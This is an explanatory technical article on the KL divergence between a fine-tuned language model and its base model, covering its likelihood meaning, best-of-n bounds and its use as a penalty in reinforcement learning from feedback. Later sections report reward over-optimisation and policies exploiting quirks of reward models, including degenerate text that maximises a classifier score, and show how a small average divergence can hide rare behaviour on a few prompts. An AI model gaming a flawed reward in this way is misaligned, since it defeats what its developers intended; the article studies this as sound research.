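# KL divergence between a fine-tuned language model and its base model: its meaning as likelihood and its use as a limit on reward optimisation

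## What the KL divergence between two language models is

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different one probability distribution is from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced it in statistics in 1951, and it is now also used in information theory and machine learning. Developers fine-tune large language models that already write fluent text to make them follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. They usually use the KL divergence to measure how far this fine-tuning has moved a model from where it began. Many developers also add the KL divergence to the training objective as a penalty for moving too far.

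Researchers use the same definition of KL divergence but disagree about what it is good for. Some treat it as a limited allowance that an optimiser uses up, and others see it as the result of a Bayesian update. Others think it is a poor safeguard, because a model can make rare and extreme errors while the divergence stays small.

### Models as distributions over responses

A language model takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a response, a program samples one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model again, and stops when it draws a special end marker. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of the whole response:

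$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $y_t$ is the response's $t$-th token (the last being the end marker), and $y_{<t}$ is everything before that token. A model that predicts one token at a time therefore also assigns a probability to every complete response, including responses that are never sampled. The letter $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where a rule that gives probabilities to actions is called a "policy", and here the action is the response.

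*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) defines a language model as a distribution over all finite strings of symbols. There are infinitely many such strings, so nobody can compute the divergence between two neural language models by adding up every term. Practitioners estimate it from samples instead.

### The training sequence and the reference model

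Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of text until it predicts the next token well. The model then imitates its sources well, including their faults. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people share. Developers want a model to know about the misconception, but not to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

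*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, described the sequence that became standard after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), human labellers wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Labellers then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate network, the reward model, to score responses to a prompt in agreement with the rankings. The final stage was reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. The SFT model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the SFT model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Newer recipes add more stages. Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how many of them replace the reward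 model with a check, such as whether the final answer is correct.

The reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the frozen copy from which developers measure the divergence. For InstructGPT it was the SFT model, and Rafailov and colleagues make the same choice, but other models can serve as the reference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) had no stage of training on human demonstrations. It started from a pre-trained GPT-2 model for summarisation, and from the same model trained further on a collection of books for continuing a passage in a given style. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning itself.

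The choice of reference model affects how to read any published figure. The InstructGPT team ran supervised fine-tuning for 16 passes over the demonstrations. A divergence measured from the resulting SFT model excludes whatever distance this training put between that model and raw GPT-3.

### The definition, with three responses

For one prompt $x$, the KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference is

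$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely a response is under the tuned model than under the reference. Weighting each log ratio by $\pi(y \mid x)$ makes the sum an average over responses sampled from the tuned model. Researchers then average this over a set of prompts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

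Suppose a prompt allows only three responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Fine-tuning changes these to 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, making C the most likely response.

| Response | Reference | Tuned | Log-likelihood ratio | Share of KL(π‖π_ref) | Share of KL(π_ref‖π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −0.22 | +1.98 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.10 | +0.11 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
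| C | 0.01 | 0.80 | +4.38 | +3.51 | −0.04 |
| Total (nats) | | | | 3.30 | 1.92 |

The divergence of the tuned model from the reference is 3.30 nats, and response C contributes nearly all of it. Response A has a negative log ratio because the tuned model assigns it a lower probability than the reference does, so it lowers the average slightly. The entries in the last column differ from their total by 0.01 because of rounding.

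The KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number $r$, $\log r \le r - 1$. When $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, the average of $r - 1$ under $\pi$ is at most zero, because the reference probabilities sum to one. The average of $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ is therefore also at most zero, so its negative, the KL divergence, is at least zero. It equals zero only when the two distributions are the same.

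### Per token and per response

Because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, its log-likelihood ratio is a sum over tokens:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The KL divergence between two models over whole texts splits in the same way. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) derives that it equals the expected sum of the KL divergences between the models' next-token distributions. Each next-token divergence compares the two models after the same preceding text, which the tuned model generates. *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks* (2024) states the theorem as a sum over all possible preceding texts, with each comparison weighted by how often the first model, here the tuned one, generates that text.

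The KL divergence weights each response by its probability under the tuned model, which is easy to overlook. Averaging the two models' next-token differences over a fixed set of documents measures something else, and may miss a change that appears only after the tuned model has written something unlike any of the documents.

Small differences at each token add up over a long response. Suppose the reference model gives two possible next words a probability of 50% each, and the tuned model gives them 57% and 43%. The divergence at that token is about 0.01 nats, a shift no reader would notice. If every token in a 1,000-token response diverges by that much, the total is about 10 nats.

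Papers and training logs report KL divergence sometimes per token and sometimes per response, and the same number means very different things in the two cases. In one set of experiments, Ziegler and colleagues held the divergence near a target of 8 nats per 24-token response, or a third of a nat per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token response would have a divergence of 333 nats, whereas a total of 8 nats would average 0.008 per token. If a model learns to write answers twice as long, its divergence per response roughly doubles even when the rate per token stays the same. Comparing two runs therefore requires the same unit and, for per-response figures, similar response lengths.

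### Why it is not a distance

People who train models often say "KL distance". Lambert defends the phrase as convenient but notes that KL divergence lacks the formal properties of a distance. The three-response example shows each way it fails to be one.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, so it is not a distance. In this example, the divergence of the tuned model from the reference is 3.30 nats, and the divergence of the reference from the tuned model is 1.92 nats. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the tuned model's responses, is usually called reverse KL, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which averages over the reference's responses, is usually called forward KL.

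KL divergence also differs from a distance in that it can violate the triangle inequality, under which a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. Suppose a third model is halfway between the two, with probabilities 0.50, 0.095 and 0.405. The KL divergence of the tuned model from the halfway model is 0.39 nats, and that of the halfway model from the reference is 1.21. The sum is 1.60 nats, less than half of the direct divergence of 3.30. A developer who resets the reference to a recent checkpoint and adds up the divergences from each stage can therefore greatly understate the divergence from the first model.

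Unlike the distance between two points, KL divergence can be infinite. The reverse KL would be infinite if the reference model gave C a probability of zero while the tuned model sometimes wrote it. Neural language models ordinarily give every token a positive probability, so zeros arise mostly when someone truncates the distribution, for instance by allowing only the 50 most likely tokens. Because there are infinitely many possible strings, the sum can also diverge when no probability is zero, though Amini and colleagues assume that it does not.

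### What each direction penalises

*Statistical Divergence Measures*, a lecture from the open-source economics project QuantEcon, explains that KL divergence is large when the distribution that supplies the samples puts substantial probability on outcomes to which the other gives almost none. The opposite case adds very little. In the table above, almost all of the reverse KL comes from C, which the tuned model writes often and the reference hardly ever did. Almost all of the forward KL comes from A, which the reference favoured and the tuned model has largely dropped. Reverse KL therefore mainly penalises new behaviour, while forward KL mainly penalises the loss of old behaviour.

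The contrast is sharper when a model collapses onto one answer. If the fine-tuned model always wrote A, the reverse KL would be only log(1/0.90), or 0.105 nats, while the forward KL would be infinite. If it always wrote C, the reverse KL would be 4.61 nats. Rafailov and colleagues credit the reverse-KL term with keeping responses varied and preventing collapse onto single high-reward answers, but this arithmetic supports that claim only when the single answer was improbable under the reference. Any one long response nearly always is. If the reference gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.7, a model that wrote only that answer would have a reverse KL of 71 nats. Narrowing towards a tone or format that is already common in the reference's responses adds far less to the KL.

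Textbooks describe forward KL as mode-covering, because a model that minimises it has to give probability to everything the other distribution does, and reverse KL as mode-seeking, because the model may concentrate on one region and ignore the rest. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two as penalties in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using a small open model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Reverse KL worked better, and the proposed explanation is that forward KL keeps the model's choices more random than is useful for mathematics. This seems plausible, but the comparison covers only one model and one kind of task.

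### Maximum likelihood minimises the forward KL

Forward KL has a much larger part in the making of language models than its rarity as a penalty suggests, because pre-training and supervised fine-tuning both minimise it. In each of them developers adjust the parameters $\theta$ to make the training texts as probable as possible, the procedure that statisticians call maximum likelihood. Write $P$ for the distribution from which the texts come and $Q_\theta$ for the model. The loss is the average of $-\log Q_\theta(y)$ over texts $y$ from $P$, and, as *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) sets out, it splits in two:

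$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q_\theta) + H(P)$$

The entropy $H(P)$, the average of $-\log P(y)$, measures how unpredictable the text itself is. It does not depend on $\theta$, so any change in $\theta$ that lowers the loss lowers the KL divergence from the data to the model by the same amount. QuantEcon notes that for continuous data, the KL divergence from a finite sample to a smooth density is infinite, so the argument must use the population distribution instead of the sample. This problem does not arise for text because tokens are discrete.

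The direction of the KL divergence used in training affects the resulting model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that gave zero probability to any text in its training corpus would have an infinite loss, so training drives it to keep some probability on everything there. A pre-trained model therefore puts a little weight on nearly every kind of writing in its corpus, including kinds its developers would rather not see. When such a model later serves as the reference, the reverse KL is finite for most sorts of behaviour, and not very large for behaviour that was merely uncommon. Even a model that always gave response C, which has a probability of one in a hundred under the reference, would have a reverse KL of only 4.61 nats.

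### The penalised objective

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, developers look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x, y) \,\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \,\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, $r$ the reward and $\beta$, the KL coefficient, a positive number that the developers choose. In practice, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the reward model's score usually arrives at the end of the response, while the penalty falls on each token as $\beta$ times that token's log-likelihood ratio. By the sum over tokens above, these charges average out to $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the whole response. A developer who divides the penalty by length but keeps the same $\beta$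 has made it a thousand times weaker for a response of 1,000 tokens.

$\beta$ is the amount of reward needed to offset one nat of divergence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes it as determining how much reward justifies a given departure from the starting model. If response C has a reward of 4 and the other two have 0, the reference model averages 0.04 and the tuned model 3.20, a gain of 3.16 for 3.30 nats. With the penalty included, the tuned model scores higher than the reference if $\beta$ is below about 0.96, and lower if it is above that. The best policy at a given $\beta$ is the reference distribution reweighted by the exponential of reward over $\beta$, which may be neither of these two. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, and for some experiments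 they adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold a target divergence.

They gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied. It also helped define the task, since their labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. The reason most relevant to what follows is that a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy's outputs close to such text.

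A reward model approximates what the developers want. The score that training maximises is called the proxy reward, and the score that represents what the developers want is called the gold reward. With human preferences, the gold reward would be careful human judgement of every response, which is too expensive to collect in quantity. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a synthetic gold reward. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of humans, to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. The stage in which the gold reward falls is called over-optimisation.

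Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from over-fitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model scores better on the proxy even on new prompts, but the proxy is flawed. It may score long, confident answers too highly, or reward a rare token because of some accident of its own training. The gold reward in the synthetic experiment is also a network fitted to human comparisons, so the turning point that Gao and colleagues measured is where a proxy's scores stop tracking that network's, and human judges might place it elsewhere.

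## What a number of nats means in terms of likelihood

The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward must offset one nat of divergence, but it does not show how large a change one nat is. Nats can be converted into betting odds, file size, a number of discarded samples, or an upper limit on how often a rare event can happen. Each conversion follows from the definition in a few lines, and the same number of nats can look large in one and negligible in another.

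### Evidence about which model wrote a text

Suppose someone has a response and must decide whether the tuned model or the reference model wrote it. By Bayes' rule, the response multiplies the odds in favour of the tuned model by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{tuned} \mid x, y)}{P(\text{reference} \mid x, y)} = \frac{P(\text{tuned})}{P(\text{reference})} \times \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

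Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each new response adds its log-likelihood ratio to the log odds. The statistician I. J. Good called the log-likelihood ratio the weight of evidence. If the tuned model wrote the responses, the average weight of evidence per response is the KL divergence of the tuned model from the reference.

In the three-response example, C is 80 times as likely under the tuned model as under the reference. Someone who starts with even odds on which model is writing should move to 80 to 1 for the tuned model after seeing one C, and to 6,400 to 1 after a second. A is 9 times as likely under the reference, so seeing an A shifts the odds towards the reference by that factor. If the tuned model is writing, it produces C so often that the evidence in its favour grows by 3.30 nats per response on average, equivalent to multiplying the odds by 27 each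 time. If the reference is writing, the evidence in its favour grows on average by the forward KL, 1.92 nats per response.

KL divergence was originally defined in terms of likelihood. Kullback and Leibler (1951) presented it in *On information and sufficiency* as a generalisation of Claude Shannon's definition of information, but the statistical problem behind it was discrimination, or working out which of two populations a sample came from. The textbook chapter *Reference posterior distributions* explains that they took the log-likelihood ratio as the information in one observation, then took its mean. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback-Leibler-type distance measures* lists "information for discrimination" as one of the names statisticians still use for the measure.

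Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to log odds of log 100, or 4.6, so an observer who starts from even odds needs roughly 4.6/KL responses to reach 100 to 1. The same calculation works for tokens. In the earlier example, where a model shifts a 50% choice between two words to 57%, the divergence was about 0.01 nats per token, so about 460 tokens would be enough, which is less than a page. Ziegler and colleagues held some of their models near 8 nats per response, where a typical single response gives odds of about 3,000 to 1.

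During the Second World War, Abraham Wald devised a test that adds up log-likelihood ratios one observation at a time and stops as soon as the total passes an upper or a lower threshold. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* simulates this test on pairs of simple distributions, with thresholds at log odds of 2.89 and −2.25. For a pair whose KL divergence works out at 0.25 nats, dividing the thresholds by the divergence gives between 9 and 12 observations, and the test took 11.1 on average. For a pair at 3.25 nats, the same division gives less than one observation, which is impossible, and the test took 1.59. The 4.6/KL rule is therefore reasonable when the divergence per response is small, but it underestimates the number of responses needed when the divergence is large.

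The rule also assumes an observer who can compute both models' probabilities. For a fixed number of responses, no test with the same rate of false alarms catches more true cases than thresholding the likelihood ratio. A person who only reads the text has less information and will usually need more text. Very large divergences also differ little as evidence. At 30 nats a typical response already gives odds of ten trillion to one, so a run that ends at 60 nats is no easier to recognise in practice.

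### Extra length in the wrong code

A compression program saves space by giving short codes to likely texts and long codes to unlikely ones. The best code for a distribution $Q$ spends $-\log_2 Q(y)$ bits on the text $y$, ignoring the rounding to whole bits. Suppose an engineer stores the tuned model's responses but uses a code designed for the reference model. Working in nats, the average length is

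$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = H(\pi) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is the expected message length per item under the best code for the tuned model, and the KL divergence is the expected extra length under a code built on the wrong distribution. The reference page *Kullback Leibler Distance (KL)* defines the measure this way. QuantEcon describes the extra length as excess surprise, which is how much more events surprise someone who expects the wrong distribution than someone who expects the right one.

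In the example with three responses, the reference model's code uses 6.64 bits for C and the tuned model's code uses 0.32. For A, the reference's code uses 0.15 bits and the tuned model's uses 3.32. Averaged over the tuned model's responses, the reference's code uses 5.68 bits per response and the tuned model's code uses 0.92. The difference is 4.76 bits, or 3.30 nats.

The same divergence can look small as a percentage of code length and very large as odds. If a response has 1,000 tokens and the tuned model's own code needs about one bit per token, the response takes up about 1,000 bits. A divergence of 10 nats, or 14.4 bits, means that using the base model's code instead adds only 1.4%, so the two models look nearly the same by file size. Yet 10 nats of evidence gives odds of 22,000 to 1, so an observer with access to both models would hardly ever confuse them. Both conclusions are right,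 because the evidence depends on the total number of extra bits, while the file-size comparison divides that total by the length of the whole encoded response.

### Keeping one response in so many

A developer can also change a model's outputs without training anything, by sampling from the reference model and throwing away the responses that fail some test. Let $A$ be the set of responses that pass and $P(A)$ the reference model's probability of writing one of them. The responses that survive have the distribution

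$$\pi_A(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{P(A)} \quad \text{for } y \text{ in } A$$

and probability zero elsewhere. Every surviving response has the same log-likelihood ratio, $-\log P(A)$, so the average is $-\log P(A)$ too. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) uses this case to explain why the KL divergence measures an amount of optimisation. A divergence of $k$ nats is what results from keeping one response in $e^k$. One nat corresponds to keeping about one in 2.7, the 3.30 nats of the three-response example to one in 27, and 10 nats to one in 22,000.

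A developer who doesn't know $P(A)$ can estimate the divergence from the number of attempts. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves this for sampling until a response reaches a given score. If the first success comes on attempt $M$, the sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{M-1}$ equals the KL divergence on average. A success on the hundredth attempt gives an estimate of 5.2 nats. One such estimate is noisy, but a developer can average many of them without computing any likelihoods.

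The equivalence concerns only the size of the change, so a tuned model at 3.30 nats need not resemble a filtered version of its reference. The one in the example does not, because it still writes all three responses. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) warn in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that policies with the same KL divergence can behave radically differently. In their experiments, response length differed widely between models, and the estimated KL did not reflect these differences.

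### Best-of-n sampling

In best-of-$n$ sampling, the best-known form of selection, the developer draws $n$ responses from the reference model, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the highest-scoring one. It needs no training, and people have long compared reinforcement learning against it, partly because its KL divergence has a simple formula.

To derive the formula, replace each response's score by its rank $u$, the fraction of the reference model's responses that score lower. If no two responses tie, and no single response has an appreciable probability, the rank of a random response is uniform between 0 and 1. All $n$ samples rank below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the best of them has density $n u^{n-1}$. Since the reference's ranks have density 1, the likelihood ratio of a response with rank $u$ is also $n u^{n-1}$, and

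$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n + (n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log u \, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step uses the fact that the average of $\log u$ under the density $n u^{n-1}$ is $-1/n$.

For large $n$ the formula is close to $\log n - 1$, so best-of-$n$ diverges from the reference about as much as a filter that keeps the top $e/n$ of responses. A filter that keeps only the top $1/n$ diverges more because it removes every response below its threshold, while the best of $n$ samples sometimes falls below that threshold.

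The win rate is the probability that a policy's response scores higher than a response from the reference model, with ties counting as half. Among $n + 1$ responses drawn from the reference model, each is equally likely to score highest. The last one therefore beats the best of the first $n$ with probability $1/(n+1)$, so best-of-$n$ has a win rate of $n/(n+1)$. A filter that keeps the top-scoring fraction $p$ of responses has a win rate of $1 - p/2$, because a reference response falls below the threshold and loses with probability $1 - p$, and otherwise wins half the time.

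| n | KL of best-of-n (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Win rate of a filter with the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 73.5% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.90% | 99.86% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% | 99.998% |

Since the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$, large values require many samples. OpenAI estimates about 60,000 samples for 10 nats and recommends best-of-$n$ only for small amounts of optimisation. Best-of-$n$ needs all $n$ samples for every prompt, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning needs one sample per answer.

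Nearly all of the win rate comes in the first two nats. Going from 16 samples to 1,000 adds 4 nats but raises the win rate by less than 6 percentage points. But the win rate measures only which response scored higher, not by how much. The average score may keep rising for much longer if the reference model's best responses are far better than its good ones.

Gui and colleagues compared best-of-$n$ with the policy that has the highest possible win rate at the same divergence. This optimal policy reweights the reference by $e^{cu}$, where $u$ is the rank as before and the constant $c$ sets the divergence. For two samples, at 0.19 nats, it wins about 67.6% of the time, against 66.7% for best-of-2. This gap of less than one percentage point is the largest they found for any $n$, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. Best-of-$n$ is therefore a demanding standard for trained models, at least on this criterion.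 But the win rate is measured with the same score used to select the responses, so if the reward model is flawed, responses that people dislike could have the same high win rate. Experiments such as those of Gao and colleagues are needed to measure how the gold reward changes as the divergence grows.

### Why the best-of-n formula is only an upper bound

Many papers state $\log n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound, and that the true value can be far lower. In their simplest counterexample, the reference model has two equally likely outputs, a good one with reward 1 and a bad one with reward 0. Best-of-$n$ returns the bad output only if all $n$ samples are bad, which has probability $2^{-n}$. As $n$ grows, the policy approaches one that always gives the good output. The reference gives that output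 half the time, so the divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. For $n = 4$ the true value is 0.46 nats and the formula gives 0.64, while for $n = 1{,}000$ the formula gives 5.91. The win rate against the reference approaches 0.75 instead of 1, because the reference also produces the good output half the time, and a tie counts as half a win.

The proof also uses ranks. In a model with discrete outputs, each response occupies an interval of ranks, from $a$ to $b$, whose width is its probability under the reference. Best-of-$n$ returns that response with probability $b^n - a^n$. The formula gives each rank in the interval its own likelihood ratio, even though they all stand for the same text, so it counts differences that can't be observed in the output. Beirami and colleagues show that the formula's excess over the true KL divergence on each interval is itself a KL divergence multiplied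 by the interval's probability. The excess is therefore never negative, and summing over the intervals gives the bound.

The formula works well when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice in $n$ attempts. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. For 1,000 samples from a model that gives no response more than one chance in a billion, this limit is 0.002 nats. Long open-ended answers easily meet the condition, but short factual ones do not. With Google's Gemma 9B as the reference model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about 20 samples.

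In another of their examples, a model has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of one in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. As $n$ rises, the divergence first levels off near 1.4 nats, where the policy nearly always gives the second-best output. When $n$ approaches 10,000, the samples begin to include the best output and the divergence climbs towards 9.2 nats. The formula's value rises smoothly throughout, so it shows neither the plateau nor the later climb.

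Published comparisons that use the formula overstate how far best-of-$n$ has moved from the reference. Beirami and colleagues conclude that its real trade-off between win rate and divergence is at least as good as the published results show. This error doesn't weaken the case for best-of-$n$, but it can make a reinforcement-learning run look better by comparison than it is.

### How far the probability of an event can rise

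A developer often cares less about the whole distribution than about one kind of behaviour, such as insulting the user or giving dangerous instructions. Let $E$ be the set of responses that show the behaviour, and suppose the reference model produces one of them with probability $p$ and the tuned model with probability $q$. Sorting every response into "in $E$" or "not in $E$" reduces each model to a biased coin. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the full divergence into two parts: the divergence between the two coins, and the average of the divergences within each group. The second part cannot be negative, so

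$$q \log \frac{q}{p} + (1-q) \log \frac{1-q}{1-p} \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which QuantEcon summarises by saying that garbling data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The rank argument for best-of-$n$ used the same principle. Even a crude classifier that sorts responses into types gives a lower bound on the divergence. If insults go from 1% to 36% of responses, the divergence must be at least about 1 nat, whatever else has changed.

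Solving the inequality for $q$ gives the highest probability that the tuned model can assign to the behaviour at a given divergence.

| Probability under the reference | Ceiling at 0.01 nats | At 0.1 nats | At 1 nat | At 10 nats | Cost of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 8% | 36% | 100% | 4.6 nats |
| 1 in a million | 0.16% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% | 13.8 nats |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.3% | 39% | 27.6 nats |

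A behaviour that the reference model shows once in a million responses can therefore appear in nearly one response in ten after a change of one nat. Even 0.01 nats per response allows the behaviour to become about 1,600 times as likely. The tuned model reaches these ceilings if it raises the total probability of $E$ to $q$ and keeps the relative probabilities the same within $E$ and within the set of responses outside it.

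When fine-tuning raises the frequency of a behaviour from one in a million responses to 9.5%, each response that shows it has a log-likelihood ratio of about 11.5 nats, which is very strong evidence that something has changed. But only 9.5% of responses have that ratio, and the others have one slightly below zero, so the average, which is the KL divergence, is about 1 nat. A small KL divergence therefore limits typical responses much more tightly than rare ones.

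Averaging over prompts hides more. If a response has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference, making it certain gives a KL divergence of 13.8 nats on that prompt. A model could therefore do this on 7% of prompts, stay identical to the reference on all the others, and still average about 1 nat. Testing it on a few prompts outside that 7% would show no difference. Looking at the largest log-likelihood ratios in a sample, prompt by prompt, would reveal such a change much faster than the average does, provided the sample includes at least one affected prompt.

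A developer therefore cannot keep rare behaviour rare just by keeping the divergence small. How much this matters depends on how bad the rare responses are. The same calculation is the starting point for the argument that KL is a poor safeguard against heavy-tailed reward errors, whose extreme values are not exponentially rare.

The inequality gives useful protection when the reference probability is small enough for the given divergence. At 0.01 nats, a behaviour that the reference shows in fewer than about 0.16% of responses stays below 1%. At 1 nat, the same guarantee requires a reference probability below about one in $10^{46}$. A particular hundred-token string of random characters might easily be that improbable, but a recognisable kind of bad behaviour almost never is, because it can be written in so many ways and pre-training leaves some probability on most of them.

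Lowering a probability adds much less divergence than raising one, since reverse KL mainly penalises new behaviour. Removing a behaviour found in half of the reference model's responses takes only 0.69 nats, and removing one found in 1% takes 0.01 nats.

The ceilings apply to policies in general, and a particular way of changing a model may have a much lower one. In best-of-$n$, for example, the likelihood ratio $n u^{n-1}$ never exceeds $n$. With 1,000 samples, a one-in-a-million behaviour can reach at most about one in a thousand, however highly the reward model scores it, because usually none of the samples will contain it. Another policy with the same 5.91 nats could show the behaviour in 48% of its responses. OpenAI remarks, in comparing best-of-$n$ with reinforcement learning, that "not all nats are equal". The remark was about how efficiently each method turns divergence into reward,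 but it applies at least as well to rare events, because best-of-$n$ limits the likelihood ratio of every response, while a KL penalty limits only the average of its logarithm.

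## The view that KL is a budget for optimising an imperfect reward

A KL penalty limits only an average, but developers have a good reason to use one. The text on which a reward model is reliable usually comes from the reference model or a similar one. Training favours the responses that score highest, so on other text it tends to find responses that the reward model scores too highly. With a penalty on every nat of divergence, moving away from the reference improves the training objective only where the score rises by more than the penalty. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) justifies the penalty as a way to keep the policy from drifting into highly rewarded gibberish.

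On this view, a fine-tuned model can diverge from its base model by only a limited number of nats before its reward scores become unreliable, and the developer should get as much reward as possible within that limit.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tested how long such scores stay reliable. They split their human comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then optimised policies against models from one half and scored those policies with models from the other. The two sets of scores agreed closely early in training. Later the held-out models always gave lower scores, which suggests that the policies had begun to exploit quirks of the models they were trained against. Larger reward models were more robust to this. The gap between the scores may understate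 the problem, because reward models trained on similar data can share mistakes.

### From melodies to language models

The penalty is older than large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Tutor*, took it from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises a reward but pays for deviating from a prior policy. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs and froze a copy. They then used reinforcement learning to make another copy follow rules based on a composition textbook, with the objective

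$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]/c - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

where $p$ is the frozen network and $q$ the one in training. Multiplying by $c$ gives the objective that language-model developers use now, with $c$ in the place of $\beta$. The team's reason was that hand-written rewards are incomplete and often can't be fully trusted. Imitating the data alone had its own faults: 63% of the original network's notes belonged to excessively repeated runs. Tuning cut this to 0.03% or less, and listeners rated the tuned melodies as more pleasing. A network trained on the rules alone, with no prior, lost what it had learned from real songs. The frozen network gave its notes an average log-probability of −3.65, which Jaques and colleagues liken to a random choice among the 38 possible actions.

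Their other experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, exposed a weakness of the method. The model could score well by writing trivial strings such as a long chain of carbon atoms, so the team added penalties for these. The tuned model still tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues attribute this partly to the original network already giving carbon a very high probability. A KL penalty does little to discourage exploiting a flaw in the reward when the reference model already produces the exploit often.

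Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to pre-trained language models in 2019. They trained on the modified reward

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

whose average penalty can be split in two:

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)] + \beta\, H(\pi)$$

The first term favours text that is likely under the reference model, and the second is an entropy bonus, which favours variety. Ziegler and colleagues wanted both effects.

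The reward in this test was a classifier's log odds that a passage was a positive review. A policy trained without the KL penalty gave quite different passages from novels the same continuation, which included "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Its average score was about 8.0, equivalent to a 99.97% probability of a positive review. Adding an entropy bonus without the reference term produced more varied gibberish with the same score. The KL penalty must therefore keep text readable mostly through the reference model's probabilities, since variety alone does not.

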